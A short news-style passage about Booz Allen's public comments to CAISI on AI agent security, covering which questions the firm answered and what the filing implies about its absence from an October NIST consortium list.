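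The firm's answers covered threats, security practices, ways of assessing an agent's security, and limits on where agents operate. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, it addressed seven of CAISI's nine priority questions. It did not address the final group of questions, which included one about where government most urgently needed to collaborate with the AI industry.

The filing makes it less likely that Booz Allen is missing from the list because it pulled back from NIST's AI work in general. Anyone could comment, so the filing does not show that the firm was active in the consortium or even still a member. PwC and Palantir, which are on the October list, filed comments, and so did Leidos and Okta, which are not on it.
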